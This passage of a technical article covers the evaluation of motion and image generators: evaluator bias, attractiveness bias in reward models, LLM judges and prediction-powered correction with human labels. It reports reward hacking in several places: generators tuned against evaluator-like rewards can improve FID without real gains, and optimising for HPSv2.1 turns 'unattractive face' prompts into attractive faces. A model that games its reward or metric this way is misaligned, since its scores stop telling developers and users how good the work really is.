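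The paper's explanation is that the evaluator more easily recognises motions like those it saw in training. A generator that produces typical motions can therefore outscore real human motion, as also happened in RoleMotion. The raters were asked about text match, which is what R-Precision is supposed to measure, so a difference in the question doesn't explain the disagreement. How natural the movement looked may still have influenced their answers.

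The size of DiMo's lead over MotionGPT-3 is less certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons with real motion imply that DiMo would beat MotionGPT-3 about 65% of the time. The choices among three generators, based on 1,060 samples, imply only 55%.

FID orders the sources as the raters did, but four sources are too few to establish that it generally agrees with people.

The paper also tests two rewards for tuning the generator with reinforcement learning. For the default reward, a frozen copy of DiMo captions the generated motion, and CLIP measures how similar this caption is to the original. The alternative reward uses a separately trained text-and-motion encoder, set up much like the evaluator that computes the metrics.

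| Reward | Top-1 R-Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.528 | 0.050 |
| DiMo's own captions | 0.528 | 0.047 |
| encoder resembling the evaluator | 0.526 | 0.041 |

The encoder reward gave the best FID, but the developers kept the captioning reward as the default because the encoder would make optimisation harder to separate from evaluation. If the reward model has learned an embedding space like the evaluator's, training can lower FID by moving the generated motions towards the real ones in that space, without making them look more real. FID can't show whether the improvement from 0.047 to 0.041 is genuine, but a blind comparison of the two tuned versions could.

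The captioning reward can also fail. If DiMo confuses left turns with right turns, it may describe an incorrect motion with the correct words and reward it. But this error is less likely to match the evaluator's errors, so the metrics are more likely to expose it.

### When the raters are biased too

Human judgements can share a bias with the scorers trained on them. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces one such bias from raters to scorers, generators and rankings.

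Mannering and colleagues told 47 participants that they would be ranking AI-generated faces. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, by image quality or aesthetic preference, and then rated how attractive each face was. Two of the four faces in every set were in fact real photographs. By comparing only these two, the researchers could largely exclude differences in image quality.

Participants tended to rank the more attractive photograph higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for quality and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The effect was stronger under the aesthetics instruction (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had already ranked it first.

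Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between real and generated faces and estimate the effect on a leaderboard. When the generated faces were much more attractive (an average of 67.9 out of 100 against 34.1), they led by about 124 Elo points, or 67% of comparisons won. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points, or 52% of comparisons won. The researchers selected the faces to differ in attractiveness, so the 124-point lead shows what could happen on a leaderboard but doesn't measure the distortion in existing ones.

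To evaluate the scorers, they digitally edited 100 photographs, changing one of 40 facial attributes at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any of the other 39 attributes with every scorer in the table except ImageReward, and it was not among the top five for plain CLIP. An edit can change more than the intended attribute, which may inflate these figures. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two datasets.

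A developer who labelled with PickScore and evaluated with HPSv2.1 would therefore probably miss this bias, and the raters in a final user study might too.

The bias can even override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to optimise the images for HPSv2.1, which is supposed to reward images that match the prompt. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while a separate model's average estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

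To correct the scorers, the researchers added a multiple of the estimated attractiveness to each score, choosing the multiple so that the corrected scores were nearly independent of attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method works only for a trait that the developer has identified and can measure. The correction would also be wrong for prompts that ask for an attractive face.

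In human evaluations, asking raters about text match and visible defects separately, as in the pilot described earlier, can reduce the problem. For motion, every generator's output should be shown on the same body, so that raters don't favor one because of how the figure looks.

### Evaluating unfamiliar prompts

Standard motion benchmarks mostly use prompts that resemble the evaluator's training captions. The unfamiliar prompts in *T2MBench* were written mainly with the help of language models. They cover dynamic movement (275 prompts), complex sequences (270), expressive or imagined interactions (200) and exact control (280). By the benchmark's own measure, only 3.6% of them overlap with the HumanML3D captions.

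Its evaluation has three parts:

- **A model judge.** GPT-5.2 receives every third frame of a motion, joined into one long strip with the body parts in different colours. It scores completeness, order, use of the right body parts, physical plausibility and the absence of extra actions.
- **Automatic metrics.** Some measure text match with embeddings, including R-Precision. Others measure variety or physical faults such as sliding feet and limbs that pass through the body.
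- **Numerical accuracy.** For 200 prompts, the benchmark compares the motion with a stated target, such as moving 2.8 metres backwards or keeping the right hand 15 centimetres in front of the head.

The numerical test depends least on a model's judgment, because people checked the targets that GPT-5.2 extracted from the prompts, and the error is calculated from joint positions. A generator can still score well with poor motions. MaskControl, for example, can adjust its output to follow a given joint trajectory. With trajectories that GPT-5.2 derived from the prompts, it came much closer to most targets than the other generators, but its movements were often implausible.

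The embedding metrics are harder to trust on unfamiliar prompts. MDM is among the best generators by top-1 R-Precision but among the worst by average distance between text and motion, although both metrics are supposed to measure how well the motion matches the text.

GPT-5.2 became the judge after a comparison of six models with five human raters. The models and raters all scored 50 motions from one generator, HY-Motion 1.0, and GPT-5.2 came closest to the raters' average on every criterion. Its average error ranged from 1.24 points for the order of actions to 3.16 for completeness. These errors are substantial because the 14 generators' total scores over all five criteria differ by only about ten points.

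A small average error also doesn't prove that a judge can rank motions. If the raters gave most motions similar scores, a judge that gave every motion the same middling score would have a small error even though it couldn't tell them apart. The comparison used only long prompts with several stages, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 judges motions from short prompts or the typical faults of other generators.

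The project also released two datasets built from these scores. For each of 745 prompts, one contains the motion with the highest physical score among the 14 generators, and the other contains the one with the highest semantic score. A physics simulation provides good evidence of the physical dataset's quality. A simulated humanoid could follow 91% to 98% of the dataset's motions, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 69% to 74% of randomly chosen motions.

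The paper gives only one visual example for the semantic dataset. The score used to select motions combines GPT-5.2's judgements with embedding metrics, so a generator trained on the selected motions could learn the errors of both. Others cannot reproduce the score with confidence because the published weights add up to 0.9, and top-3 R-Precision is listed as a component but has no weight.

### Correcting a ranker with human labels

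Adding automatic labels reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. Suppose people prefer a tuned generator to the untuned one in 55% of comparisons, but the ranker scores it higher in 70%. With 10,000 automatic labels, the estimate is 70% with a margin of error of 0.9 points. With a million labels, the margin falls to 0.09 points, but the estimate is still 15 points too high.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) shows that confidence intervals can be misleading when evaluators treat automatic votes as human votes. The paper computes 90% intervals this way for 73 models on Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbot answers. The intervals contained the true human win rate for only 19% of the models.

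A small set of human labels can remove this bias. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The developer has the ranker judge a large set of $N$ pairs and has both people and the ranker judge a further $n$ pairs. The difference between their verdicts on the smaller set then corrects the ranker's result on the larger one:

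$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

For each pair, $s$ is 1 if a person prefers the tuned generator and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde s$ is the ranker's label. Suppose the ranker chooses the tuned generator in 70% of the large set and 69% of the small set, and people prefer it in 54% of the small set. The corrected win rate is then 70 + (54 − 69) = 55%.

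The estimate is unbiased however poor the ranker is, provided the developer draws the human-labelled pairs at random from the same kind of data. Pairs chosen because they looked difficult would give the wrong correction. Its precision does depend on the ranker:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

With many automatic labels, the first term is negligible. Suppose the win rate is near 50% and the ranker errs equally often in both directions. If the ranker agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs, the second term is $(1-a)/n$. The estimate from human labels alone has a variance of $0.25/n$, so plain correction improves precision only if the ranker agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs.

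*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids the loss from a weak ranker by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one. In this example, the best weight for the corrected estimate is $2a-1$, which gives a variance $1-(2a-1)^2$ times that of human labels alone. The table shows the standard errors for 400 human labels.

| Method | Ranker agrees on 60% | Ranker agrees on 90% |
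|---|---|---|
| human labels only | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| plain correction | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| optimal weighting | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| human labels saved by optimal weighting | 4% | 64% |

The developer would need 384 human labels with the weaker ranker, or 144 with the stronger one, to match the precision of 400 human labels without a ranker.

Rankers often do better on some prompts than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the correction separately to each group of prompts in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Suppose a ranker agrees with people on 90% of single-action prompts but only 50% of prompts about order, and each kind makes up half of the test. Its overall agreement is 70%, which saves 16% of the human labels. Using a separate weight for each group doubles the saving to 32%, and moving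 some of the human labels from single-action prompts to prompts about order raises it to 36%.

The correction removes only the ranker's departure from the raters. If both favour attractive faces, the corrected win rate will favour them too.

### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that any unbiased correction of this kind can save at most a share $\rho^2$ of the human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts. They also prove that if the judge's rate of agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so even unlimited automatic labels can't replace more than half of the human ones.

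The condition holds when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. An example is a new model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with a judge that assesses 85% of the answers correctly. In the example with 90% agreement, the evaluated generator's score is its win rate, 50%, so the condition doesn't hold and a saving of 64% is possible. If the generator instead won 80% of comparisons and the ranker agreed with people on 80% of pairs, the condition would hold. The ranker would then save about 26%, assuming equal error rates on wins and losses.

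Even where the limit does not apply, large savings require high agreement. Near a win rate of 50%, the ranker must agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to save half the labels. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark on which GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found savings of less than half for every model.

Disagreement between raters further limits the share of labels a ranker can save. If raters agree only as often as ImageReward's do, even a perfect ranker would match a single rater on about 77% of pairs, and so would save only 30% of the labels.

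A ranker that often agrees with people can still have a large bias. If it agrees with them on 90% of pairs but all its errors favour one generator, it can overstate that generator's win rate by ten points. This is a real risk after tuning, because the generator may have learned to produce the outputs that the ranker overrates. A developer therefore needs human labels for the tuned generator and can't reuse the agreement rate or the correction from a pilot on the untuned one.

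The Arena study offers a possible way to evaluate a new model before enough votes arrive, by correcting its automatic win rate using the gaps between human and automatic votes for earlier models. The resulting intervals had a median width of 6.7 points and contained the true win rate for all 73 models. But the method assumes that the new model's gap is similar to those of earlier models. A generator tuned on the ranker's labels would probably violate that assumption if the earlier models were not tuned the same way.

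Public leaderboards pose a further problem because they often choose the next comparison based on earlier votes. In October 2026, the model at the top of Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have held any rank from 1 to 29, given the uncertainty in the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to such rankings. Its method gives more weight to votes on pairs of models that the platform rarely selects and sets a separate weight for the automatic judge on each pair. In large samples, the method is never less precise than human votes alone, and in simulations it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Sargent, Sun and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect judge, this kind of inference remains reliable only if the platform keeps some randomness in how it selects comparisons.

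### What to document in a release

Others can judge a preference dataset or benchmark only if they know how its labels were produced. The table gives an invented example for a motion dataset.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Ranker | TMR trained on HumanML3D, with the exact checkpoint and scoring code |
| Input format | 22 joints, 263 values per frame, 20 frames per second, the ranker's own normalisation |
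| Generators | MLD, with its checkpoint, sampling settings and random seeds; eight candidates per prompt |
| Raw scores | all eight scores for every prompt, including prompts that yielded no pair |
| Selection rule | best against worst, with a gap of at least 0.10; 31% of prompts dropped |
| Human agreement | 400 random pairs with two raters each; the ranker agrees with a rater on 64%, and the raters agree with each other on 78% |
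| Known biases | near chance on left and right; favours wide arm swings |
| Related metrics | TMR similarity is circular; Guo's encoders share the training data |

The checkpoint matters because models with the same name can give different scores. Tango 2's two CLAP checkpoints, for example, needed different thresholds. Raw scores let other developers require a larger score gap or use a different selection rule without generating the motions again. They can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In tests on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues saved more labels when they used a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts.

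The release should include the rejected candidates, or at least their scores and the number dropped for each type of prompt. Otherwise users can't tell whether a threshold removed most of the difficult prompts. It should also include the generators' names and versions, so users can tell when the data have become outdated, and the number of candidates, so they can tell how strongly the developer selected for high scores.

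The developer should publish the individual human votes, including ties, and not just a single agreement percentage. The developer should also publish the raters' instructions, since the study of faces found that changing the wording altered the raters' bias. The release should include the agreement for each type of prompt and identify which pairs were randomly sampled, because only those pairs can support a prediction-powered correction.

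The list of known biases should state how the developer tested for each one, so that readers don't assume an untested trait is harmless. People should label a benchmark's test pairs, since a ranker's errors would otherwise count as correct answers. The developer should also keep all motions for the test pairs' prompts out of the training data.
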